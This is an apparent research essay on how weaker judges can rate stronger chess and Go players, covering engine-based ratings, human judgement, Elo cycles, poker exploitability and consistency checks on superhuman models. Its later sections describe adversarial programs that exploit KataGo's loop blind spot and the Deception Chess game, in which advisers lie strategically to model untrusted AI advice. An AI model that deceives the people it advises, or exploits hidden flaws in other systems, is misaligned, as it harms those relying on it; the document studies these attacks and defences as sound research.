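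### Why bad moves reveal so much

Chess strength depends heavily on avoiding bad moves, and bad moves are easier to recognize than excellent ones. An engine can show that a move loses a knight by looking a few half-moves ahead, but it may have to look 20 ahead to show that a quiet pawn move wins.

Regan and Haworth's results fit this explanation. Between ratings of 1600 and 2700, the rate at which players choose the engine's first choice rises by less than a third, while their average error falls by more than half. Strong players differ from weak ones more in how much they lose when they miss the engine's first choice than in how often they find it. In modolief's forum discussion, *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, Regan added that his work with Tamal Biswas implies that an analyst can estimate a player's rating from the large mistakes alone.

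A weak judge can therefore rank players well as long as they still make mistakes that it can detect. Haworth and colleagues found that average error levels off as the engine searches deeper, and that stronger players require a deeper search before this happens. They argued that even Crafty's shallow analysis was enough to rank the world champions accurately, though not to rate them accurately. The many changes of place in the middle of Crafty's list make the claim about ranking too generous, but the distinction between ranking and rating is sound. A shallow search finds enough errors to separate players who make many from players who make few, but misses too many to measure their absolute level correctly.

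By the same explanation, the scale should stop working once players are strong enough relative to the judge. As players improve, their errors become rarer and take a deeper search to detect. Eventually the judge can't search deeply enough to find most of the remaining errors, and a growing share of the moves it reports as errors are correct moves that it has misjudged.

### The problems a player sets

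Average error measures how well players solve the problems they face, but not how difficult they make the game for their opponents. In the first nine games of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, for example, four of which Karpov won, the two players' combined intrinsic rating was 2588. In games 10 to 29, which included 17 consecutive draws, it was 3002. The players can hardly have improved by 400 points within weeks, so they were probably giving each other fewer chances to go wrong. Haworth and colleagues found that drawn games generally show higher apparent skill.

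A player can make the game harder for an opponent without any loss in the engine's evaluation. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. People had reached these positions about 16 million times on Lichess in one month. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that some positions consistently favoured White and others Black. The typical imbalance was about two percentage points, or roughly 13 rating points in a game between equals. The imbalances in one group of players predicted those in another group with no accounts in common. The side that did worse also spent more time thinking.

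A player who steers towards positions that favour their side therefore gains an advantage that Stockfish's evaluation doesn't measure. Park did not randomly assign players to positions, so some of the imbalance may come from people choosing openings they play unusually well. Even then, knowing which positions suit you is a skill that average error doesn't capture.

As Riis argued, a move that sets a trap can even make a player's average error worse, because the engine's evaluation includes what the trap gives up but not how likely it is to work. Haworth and colleagues recommend comparing the evaluations at every search depth, because a tempting move looks good at shallow depths and bad at greater ones. Earlier data from Regan and Haworth may show this effect. When Rybka rated several moves as exactly equal, players chose the first one listed more often than the others. Regan and Haworth suspected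 that this move had looked better at the shallowest depths, where human attention also starts.

Adding up the errors also loses information. *Chess Signatures of Play* points out that Regan's cheating test accounts for the difficulty of each position but then sums over all of them, so the result no longer shows which positions the player got right.

### Test positions and perfect tables

In the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec tried a simpler approach. They gave people and programs 24 positions with known best moves, 12 testing tactics and 12 testing the strategic handling of pawns. According to Regan, people solved between 2 and 21 of the positions, and their scores clearly rose with rating, from players below 1600 to players above 2400. The programs' scores also broadly matched their ratings, which were 2150 for Belle and 2050 for Chess 4.9.

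Marking the test takes no chess skill once someone has established the answers, so a weak judge can apply it to much stronger players. But the test has only 24 positions. A player with an even chance on each one would average 12, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so two such players could easily finish three or four answers apart. The test also can't distinguish between players who get all 24 right. Modern engines solve the tactical half instantly. The strategic half stayed difficult for longer. Stockfish 8 had to search 26 half-moves deep before it settled on the right move in the position that Bratko and Kopec considered hardest, but this took less than 20 seconds on an old computer.

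Endgame tables remove the judge's errors because they give the true result of every position with up to seven pieces, and the number of moves a win takes. Haworth used them to define a model player that always keeps a won position but may take too long to win it. The model chooses among winning moves, each with a probability proportional to (1 + *d*)^(−*c*), where *d* is the number of moves left to the next goal, such as a capture or checkmate. At *c* = 0 it chooses among these moves at random, and as *c* grows its play approaches perfection.

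An early test came in 1978, when Ken Thompson challenged Browne, the grandmaster who beat Timman, to win with king and queen against king and rook while Belle defended from a perfect table. Browne failed at first, but after studying the ending he tried again and captured the rook on move 50, the last move allowed. Haworth estimated *c* at about 19 from about 100 of Browne's moves. With that value, a player is about five times as likely to choose a move that leaves 10 moves to the goal as one that leaves 11.

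A judge like this can't saturate, because no player is better than the table. But Browne's figure of 19 applies only to that ending. In the harder ending of two bishops against a knight, Haworth and a colleague found much lower values. Competitive games also rarely spend long in positions the tables cover, and the tables test only some of the skills used in chess. The tables may be more useful for checking other judges. If a weak engine's grades often disagree with the tables in simple endings, we have little reason to trust its grades for strong players in similar positions.

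### Stronger engines and neural networks

Alliot used Stockfish's grades to predict results between champions of different periods. According to Friedel, Alliot estimated how often each champion made mistakes in a given kind of position and how large those mistakes were. He then combined two champions' error rates to calculate their chances of a win, draw or loss. Magnus Carlsen came first, with a predicted score of 52% against Kramnik and 54% against both Fischer and Kasparov, each player in his best year.

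These differences are small, since a score of 54% corresponds to a lead of 28 rating points and 52% to a lead of 14. Some of the rankings are also surprising. The method predicted that Alexander Khalifman, who held FIDE's title for a year, would score 52% against Karpov, one of the most dominant champions in history. Alliot reported that the method predicted the results of actual encounters better than Elo ratings did. That supports the method for players who met, but nobody can test its predictions for players who never met.

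Neural networks can estimate ratings without an engine's grades. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) trained a network on Lichess games to predict both players' ratings from the moves and the time remaining after each one. From a single game, its average error was 182 points, compared with 346 for always guessing the average rating. Without the clock times, the error rose to 239. Some of the network's accuracy therefore came from how people use their time, which would be little help in rating a program.

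In one bullet game (the fastest common format) between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network estimated their ratings at 1459 and 1460, close to the data's average of 1514. Omori and Tadepalli attribute the error to the scarcity of such strong players in the training games. This failure is harder to notice than saturation because the network gave two of the strongest players on the site ordinary ratings, whereas a saturated judge would at least place them near the top of its scale.

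A newer method uses models of weaker players to help estimate the strength of stronger ones. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) used networks that imitate human chess and Go players of various levels to estimate how likely a player of each level would be to choose a given move. In Go, they found that a model of 1-dan players separated 8-dan from 9-dan players better than a model of 7-dan players did. The 7-dan model assigned about the same probability to both groups' moves, but the 1-dan model assigned clearly lower probability to the 9-dan players' moves than to the 8-dan players' moves.

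One such model is not enough. Given 20 chess games, a model of players rated about 1500 identified which of eight rating groups they came from only 13.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model of players rated about 1900 managed 33.0%, and the two together reached 65.1%. This is probably because a move can be untypical of a 1500-rated player by being either too good or too bad, and a second model helps to tell which.

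The full system also used a strong engine's measurements of error size and playing-strength scores from a trained network. It identified the right group 86.2% of the time in chess and 91.7% in Go, again from 20 games. Leaving out the engine's measurements made almost no difference in Go and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in chess.

These figures came from games by many players in the same group. When Kuboki and colleagues used 15 games by a single player, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 60.4% in chess and from 89.4% to 63.2% in Go. Individual strengths and weaknesses no longer averaged out, and many players were close to the boundary between two groups. At least 96% of the estimates were still correct or off by only one group.

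Models of weak players could help here only because the researchers also had games by stronger players of known rank. The system learned from those games which departures from weak play indicate strength. It can't assign a rank above the highest groups in its training data, which were 9 dan in Go and 2400 to 2599 in chess. It would place an engine rated 3500 in the top chess group at best, alongside players the engine would beat in practically every game.

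## How well people judge play above their own level

Chess players who judge stronger players usually know the result of the game, the players' names or an engine's verdict. To find out what they can tell from the moves alone, a researcher would hide this information, ask players of known strength to rate stronger ones, and compare the raters' errors at each level. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on related skills and from games in which a weaker player chose between suggestions from stronger advisers.

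### Judging positions, players and oneself

How well players evaluate a chess position depends heavily on their playing strength. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) asked 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, to evaluate positions. Skill explained 44% of the variance in their errors, even though the group contained no weak players. Everyone did worse when positions were complex or one side had a large advantage. A candidate master watching a grandmaster will probably misjudge many positions that the grandmaster understands. If those errors don't favour one style of play, they could still average out over many games, as a weak engine's errors can.

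A single game gives even a strong judge little information about a player's strength. In *Guess the elo (chess)*, Chnaras, Soergel and Song used Stockfish to analyze games from a collection of one million. The size of a player's errors in one game correlated only weakly with the player's rating, while averages over several games correlated more strongly. Omori and Tadepalli's network also made large errors in estimating ratings when it had only the moves of one game, and a human spectator is unlikely to do much better.

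Raters also need to judge how hard each move was to find. *Predicting Problem Difficulty in Chess* describes a study in which players solved tactical problems and estimated their difficulty. It also describes a program trained to estimate difficulty from the lines of play an expert would be likely to consider. Judging difficulty is harder for raters who are weaker than the player, because everything they fail to solve can look equally hard. A player rated 1600 who can't solve either of two problems can't tell from that alone that one is routine for a master and the other defeats most grandmasters.

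Many players also misjudge their own strength, which they might use to judge others. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their own ability 89 points above their ratings. A player rated 1500 who believes the right figure is 1589, and correctly sees that an opponent is 200 points better, would put the opponent at 1789 instead of 1700. This raises every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order in which the player ranks opponents.

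If judges failed to notice what makes the best players better, they would rank players in the wrong order. The psychologist David Dunning argues that gaps in people's own expertise often prevent them from recognizing high competence in others, which he calls the predicament of the "flawed evaluator." His argument is about expertise in general, and how far it applies to chess is an open question.

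### Telling a machine from a person

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) tested whether players could tell if an unseen opponent was a person or a program. The 24 participants averaged about 1564 on Lichess's blitz rating scale. Each played eight games, two against each of four opponents, starting from roughly level positions at move 10. The opponent always took about ten seconds to move, so participants could not identify it by its speed. They knew that their main task was to identify the opponent, and they thought aloud as they played.

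| Opponent | Strength | Games in which participants said "engine" | Games in which they said "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human player | About 1136 | 14 | 34 |
| Maia, a network trained to imitate human players | About 1100 | 15 | 33 |
| Stockfish at level 4 of 20 | Slightly above the participants | 30 | 18 |
| Stockfish at full strength | Over 3600 | 36 | 12 |

Participants recognized full-strength Stockfish as an engine in 75% of games, but they could not distinguish Maia from the human. Across all four opponents, they were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. Someone who always answered "engine" would have been right in 75% of games because three of the four opponents were engines, though participants did not know this.

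Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and type of opponent were closely linked in this experiment. The two weakest opponents were the human and the program built to resemble one. A participant could have identified full-strength Stockfish as a machine just by assuming that any opponent who won so easily was one. To rule this out, the researchers recommend using people and engines with similar ratings.

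The participants' explanations suggest they often relied on preconceptions. Some took a blunder as proof of a human opponent, while others thought a computer had made it deliberately to seem human. They used words such as "strange" and "odd" most often about weakened Stockfish, which mixes strong moves with weaker ones that people rarely play.

Stronger participants recognized full-strength Stockfish as an engine more often, but they also mistook Maia for a human more often. The correlations between rating and answering "human" were −0.37 for Stockfish and 0.38 for Maia, and neither was statistically significant. With 24 participants, a correlation of −0.37 has a 95% interval from about −0.67 to 0.04, so the experiment can't show whether skill helped.

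The participants also rated their opponents' strength from 1 to 7, and on average they gave both versions of Stockfish higher scores than Maia and the human. Stronger participants gave lower scores to the human (a correlation of −0.43) and to Maia (−0.54), which suggests that people judged opponents partly by comparison with themselves. But the participants had played the games and knew whether they were winning or losing, so they had more evidence than a spectator who saw only a few moves would have had.

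### Two unlabelled advisers

An online commenter, Muireall, proposed an experiment that would test judgement of stronger play more directly. A player first finds an engine of about their own strength and plays many games with its advice, to establish a rating for the pair. The player then repeats this with a series of stronger engines, each within about 300 rating points of the last. Finally, the player gets unlabelled advice from two engines at once and has to work out which engine is better.

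Muireall suggests three versions. In the first, the player sees only each engine's preferred move and evaluation. In the second, the player can also look through the lines of play behind the advice. In the third, the player can use the engines in any way, including having them play each other. Muireall expects the better engine to be easier to identify in the last two versions.

The player's results would show how well they had distinguished the advisers. Suppose a player performs at 1900 with the weaker adviser alone and at 2100 with the stronger one alone. With both, a player who can always tell them apart should perform close to 2100. If every move contributes a little to the result, a player who guesses should perform at about 2000. If rare blunders decide most games, the guesser should be closer to 1900, because following the better adviser half the time might reduce serious blunders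 from four a game to two, and two can be almost as likely to lose the game as four.

How games are decided also affects how much a judge can learn from one piece of advice. Muireall's rough model of the first case, in which small advantages add up, treats a game as 30 small contests, one for each move. Chance matters more in a single contest than over a whole game, so a 300-point Elo gap between two engines shrinks to 300/√30, or about 55 points, on each move. Under the Elo formula, the better engine would win only 58% of the contests. Even a perfect judge of moves would need about 160 contests for that engine's lead over an even score to equal two standard errors. A judge who picks the better move 60% of the time would need about 4,100. If rare blunders decide games, a judge learns nothing from most moves, but can learn almost as much from recognizing one blunder as from a whole game.

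Muireall's main question is whether a given gap becomes harder to see as both engines get stronger. A player might find it easier to separate engines rated 1800 and 2100 than engines rated 2700 and 3300, although the second gap is twice as large. Regan and Haworth's data on human players give some reason to expect this. Average error fell by 0.033 pawns between players rated 1900 and 2200, but by only 0.018 between players rated 2400 and 2700. At some level, the player may be guessing no matter how large the gap is. Draws would complicate the results. They become more common as engines improve, so some real differences in strength would rarely affect the outcome of a game.

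A weaker adviser does not agree with a player more often just because it is closer to the player's level. Under the independent-error model used earlier for Crafty, with ten inferior moves in each position, a player who finds the best move half the time would agree with an adviser that finds it 90% of the time in 45.5% of positions, but with one that finds it 70% of the time in only 36.5%. The weaker adviser might agree more often if it shares the player's habits, as an engine trained on human games might. There is then a serious risk that the player will side with it.

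Muireall did not run the experiment and doubted that its results would change anyone's mind about larger questions. Nobody else appears to have run it.

### The Dreihirn

Althöfer, a German mathematician and club player, had tried something similar decades earlier. *The "Dreihirn"* ("triple brain"; Althöfer, 1985) describes a team of two chess computers and a human coordinator. Each computer proposes a move, and the coordinator chooses between them. If they propose the same move, the coordinator has to play it.

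Althöfer suggested that someone deciding which of two chess computers to buy could play a Dreihirn game with both and see whose moves they preferred more often. One of the games in the article shows how little such a count might reveal. The computers, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, proposed different moves on 21 of 33 turns. Althöfer chose Mephisto II's move 13 times and Mephisto III's 8 times, but a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven in 38% of such games. On move 28 he chose Mephisto II's move, overlooking a queen sacrifice that won the game for his opponent. Mephisto III had proposed a better move, which would have kept the position unclear.

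In 1985 Althöfer, the coordinator, was rated between 1900 and 2000, while the two computers advising him were rated about 1500. The team won 7 and lost 13 of its first 20 games against club players. By the mid-1990s he was coordinating programs rated above 2400. In *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, he puts the benefit at 200 rating points across a wide range of computer strengths. A player can apparently improve on the choices of programs that would usually beat him.

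A small control experiment suggests that his choices mattered. In 1988 he chose between two programs by flipping a coin and played the combination against each of them. It scored 16.5 points from 32 games, compared with the roughly 24 expected from a 200-point rating advantage.

The improvement doesn't show that he could tell which program was stronger. Chess computers of the time calculated short tactical sequences well but often played aimlessly in positions that needed a long-term plan. He could supply the plan by choosing moves that fitted together, and both programs had already checked their suggestions for simple tactical errors. A person who is weaker overall may still be a good judge of one part of the game. This also complicates Muireall's measure, which assumes that a player with two advisers will perform no better than with the stronger one alone. If combining their suggestions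 makes the player stronger, a high score doesn't prove that the player identified the better adviser.

Althöfer (1998) reports a match in which two programs each listed several moves and he chose one to play. The team beat the grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, where the pieces start on rearranged squares. That score corresponds to a lead of 89 Elo points, but with eight games the standard error is well over 100 points.

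### Advisers who want the player to lose

Dishonest advisers make the task harder, because they can choose when to give good advice. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reports a game meant as a rough model of people taking advice from AI systems they can't fully trust. A player, Alex, discussed each move with three stronger advisers in a text chat. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted Alex to lose. Alex was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US federation's scale, and the advisers were rated 1500 to 1600. Zane estimated the opponent, a program, at 1200 to 1300.

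Alex won but misjudged his advisers. At the end he thought it 70% likely that Aphyer, one of the two liars, was the honest one. The honest adviser was Zane, who had recommended moving the queen to d5 on move 21. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, but talked Alex out of it by inventing a risk that the queen would be trapped. Engine analysis later showed that the risk was real, so Alex avoided a serious mistake by believing the lie. On move 30 Zane recommended a pawn move that led to a simple winning endgame, but Alex found it suspicious and played something else.

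Alex found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move improved his position than to find good moves himself. The game is a weak test of that ability because the liars gave mostly good advice in the first half to gain his trust, and his opponent then collapsed before they could exploit it. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex.

A controlled experiment outside chess parallels Aphyer's success in winning trust. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) found that a strategically dishonest adviser gained more influence than an honest one over individuals, pairs and majority groups. The dishonest adviser gave false information to regain influence when people were ignoring it, whereas Aphyer planned to be honest first and lie later.

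The second game of Deception Chess had the opposite outcome. Max, a beginner, had three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, two of whom were again liars. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook on move 22, although the honest adviser called it a terrible blunder. The capture lost him his queen and the game. Afterwards Max was sure that the adviser who had recommended it was a liar. Once he learned that there had been two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

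Alex won even though he trusted the wrong adviser. Max lost but then identified both liars, and he may have worked out who was lying too late to save the game. He was also confused about chess notation and played some moves that nobody had intended. Because the gap in skill was wider, the advisers could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead with him. They argued from general principles instead, and the honest adviser struggled to show why his advice was better. Zane organized only these two games, too few to estimate how often a weaker player would choose well.

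### When the experts agree and are wrong

Strong players can share a mistaken belief even about positions with only four pieces. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, they believed that the rook had to stay close to its king because the queen would otherwise attack both at once and win the rook. According to Regan, computer analysis showed that the rook could often move away safely and harass the attacker from the side, delaying its capture for up to 31 moves. Keeping the pieces together made the attacker's task easier. Before the analysis, an expert would probably have marked some of the best defensive moves as errors.

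Walter Browne faced this defence in his first attempt against Belle and failed to win. His second attempt succeeded but took at least 19 more moves than perfect play needs. Grandmasters had presumably learned the ending against people who defended in the traditional way, so they had little reason to question that approach. Asking more grandmasters would have produced more agreement without correcting the mistake. Browne's failure to win exposed the mistake, and people could see that failure without understanding Belle's moves.

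Longer endings are even harder to judge by eye. Ken Thompson later calculated perfect play for all positions with six pieces and no pawns, and found some in which the winning side needs 243 moves to force a capture. Regan writes that many of these wins are so subtle that people think no human could carry them out. A spectator could probably watch more than a hundred perfect moves without seeing which side was making progress.

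## Checking for weaknesses that a ranking hides

A rating sums up an agent's results against many opponents, so a highly rated agent can still lose most of its games against one particular lower-rated opponent. In Go, a program that loses to amateurs beat one of the world's strongest programs in 97% of games. Years of ordinary play had not exposed the weakness it exploited, so testers have to search for such weaknesses separately.

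### Cycles and the Elo formula

Suppose three players meet equally often, and A scores 90% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. These results form a cycle, and no ranking fits them all, because whoever is ranked first loses to someone ranked lower.

Fitting Elo ratings to the results produces an order anyway. When everyone plays everyone else equally often, the formula ranks players by total points. Over two games, one against each opponent, A averages 1.3 points, C 1.0 and B 0.7. The best-fitting ratings put A 72 Elo points above C, and C 72 above B.

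| Match | Actual score of the first player | Score the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 70% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| B against C | 60% | 40% |

The ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three matches. If each player instead scored 70% against the next, and the third scored 70% against the first, all three would get the same rating, and a tester who saw only the ratings would think they were evenly matched.

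*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies of one agent can also distort the ratings. Suppose someone enters a second copy of C in the 70% cycle. B beats both copies and A loses to both, so B's rating rises and A's falls. This puts B 70 points above A, although A still scores 70% against B. The problem is a practical one for AI testing because developers often enter several versions of the same program.

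Elo ratings can misorder players even when there is no cycle. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe three players, of whom the first narrowly beats both of the others and the second beats the third by a wide margin. Say the first player scores 55% in both matches and the second scores 95% against the third. The best-fitting Elo ratings then put the second player about 77 points above the first, even though the first beats both opponents.

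The Elo formula assumes that rating gaps add up. A 55% score corresponds to a gap of 35 points and a 95% score to 511, so the first player should lead the third by 546 points and score 96% against them. The actual score is only 55%, so the fit lowers the first player's rating.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength *u* and a consistency *v*. When there are no cycles, the chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

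1 / (1 + e^(−*vᵢ* × *vⱼ* × (*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*)))

A player with low consistency scores close to 50% against everyone, so the first player in the example can have the highest strength without having to beat the third by a wide margin. A more general version of the formula can also represent cycles, but then its numbers no longer put the players in a single order.

### Where cycles are most common

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common among players of middling strength. Such players can have many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Fewer styles are competitive near the top, and there are few ways to lose to everybody at the bottom. A chart of strength (vertical) against the amount of cycling (horizontal) therefore looks like a spinning top.

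To test this, the team created about 1,000 agents per game by varying how far a program searched and the random numbers it used. Some agents deliberately tried to lose. The team then found the mixture of agents that no other agent could beat on average, removed those agents, and repeated the process with the rest. Each removed group contains one agent if the game has no cycles, whereas all three choices in rock-paper-scissors fall into one group, so larger groups indicate more cycling.

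All nine games showed the expected shape, with the largest groups in the middle. But the agents were programs rather than people, and they played Go on a 3×3 board.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy in the cycle uses its first stones to identify itself, then plays to win or resigns depending on its opponent's signal. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof doesn't show that cycles are common in real games.

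Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same pattern in human games. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess for 2013 to 2020, and added games from another chess server. They sorted the players into rating bands and counted cycles of three bands. The count was highest for ratings between about 1300 and 1700.

This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of games. Each band averages many people's results, which hides cycles between individuals. Small random differences between neighbouring bands can also look like cycles. When two bands had not played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the Elo prediction, which cannot produce a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, so the method may undercount cycles there. The peak is also at the most common ratings, where most pairs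 of bands had real results.

Other data on human players support the same conclusion. *JiangJun* (2023) found the most cycling at middling ratings in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues analyzed 4.7 million Lichess games in which players rated 2400 or more met players rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, their model showed essentially no cycles. The video game StarCraft II looked less orderly, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

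These studies sampled players who were trying to do well in general, and none trained an opponent to beat one specific agent, so they don't establish that cycles matter little when ranking the strongest agents.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did that with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a new program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies, but had no access to KataGo's weights. It started with random play and trained first against older, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more.

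The first attacking program won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo with search switched off. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end games too early under scoring rules designed for computers. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired KataGo uncovered a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a loop, and the second attacker learned to steer games towards such groups and capture them. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones.

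KataGo's strength depends partly on its visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. More visits made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

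The attacker needed about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Rated only by its games against KataGo, it would have been placed about 620 points above KataGo because it scored 97.3%. The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues' argument suggests that such cycles should be rare at KataGo's level, and they may well be rare among ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues found this one by training a program to look for it.

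People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. For comparison, the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, received two stones and extra time in an official match against KataGo in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin won 2–1, apparently without using the weakness.

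Other Go programs have the same problem. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another strong program, ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either. These rates are low, but a player that amateurs can beat should win almost none. Human players have also used the method to beat both programs and several others.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the weakness. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when that network used 4,096 visits.

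In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later KataGo networks and also tried two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence.

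| Network under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), which presents the same research. The higher figure for the May 2024 network, the newest one the team attacked, doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat, because the results came from different attackers with different amounts of training.

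The defences did make attacks take more computation. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained largely from scratch with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. All the attackers from the nine rounds used some variation of the loop weakness. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next.

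Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. An attacker used it to win 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said the problem probably arises because loops are rare in games that KataGo plays against itself, and what it learns from other kinds of fight doesn't carry over well enough. Fights involving loops can also be arranged in a vast number of ways, so each attacker probably stops searching after finding one or two flaws.

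A different network design may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, a much easier test than a match against an attacker trained on the new network. KataGo's defences also did well against old attacks.

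### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

In game theory, an agent's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could win against it than against perfect play. Poker clearly shows how being hard to exploit differs from winning matches.

Suppose the pot is $100, an opponent bets another $100, and a program holds a hand that beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand. If the program calls half the time, a bluff wins $100 as often as it loses $100, so bluffing earns nothing on average. If the program calls only 30% of the time, each bluff earns the opponent an average of $40.

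But many opponents may rarely bluff. Against someone who bets only with strong hands, every call loses $100, so the cautious program loses an average of $30 in this situation and the balanced one loses $50. In a tournament full of such opponents, the cautious program would rank higher. It could win most of its matches and still lose heavily to a player who noticed how often it folds.

According to Wang and colleagues, exploitability can be calculated exactly only in some small games. For some larger versions of poker, Lisý and Bowling used a search method to find a minimum value for exploitability. That method relies on rules of thumb specific to poker, so Wang and colleagues trained an attacker for Go instead. The attacker's results also give only a minimum, since a better attacker might win more. If an attack fails, the agent may be robust, or the attacker may not have trained long enough.

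Counterfactual regret minimization, one way to train poker programs, aims directly for play that opponents can't exploit. Programs trained this way have beaten professionals, but those wins measure results against particular people rather than against the best possible opponent.

### Stockfish and blocked positions

Self-play can also leave a known weakness in place because fixing it would win too few games. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example of a fortress, the kind of blocked position that misled older engines in Guid's thesis. White has extra pieces but can't use them, and human players can see that the position is a draw because Black can move the king back and forth forever. Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search reaches the 50-move rule, which makes the game a draw after 50 moves without a capture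 or pawn move. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better in such positions.

According to a commenter, the problem has lasted because Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, and the strength gained from recognizing fortresses has not been worth the added complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a version that fixed the problem but was slightly weaker overall.

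By a rough calculation, a fix would gain very little in such a test. If it gained half a point in one game out of 1,000, that would be worth about a third of an Elo point. If half the games are draws, the developers would need about two million games for the gain to equal two standard errors. A fix that slowed the search even slightly could easily lose more points than it gained.

This evidence comes from one constructed position and one commenter's account, and the commenter also mentions recent progress.

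### Checking whether an engine contradicts itself

A judge who can't tell whether an evaluation is correct may still notice that two evaluations contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) based a test on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester finds two or more questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

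Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero:

- **Forced moves:** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves:** The evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.
- **Board transformations:** If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
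- **Position mirroring:** If White and Black swap positions, the player to move should have the same chances as before.

Leela examined 400 positions for each evaluation. Its evaluations ran from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 separates an even position from one in which the player expects to score 75%. The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

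| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

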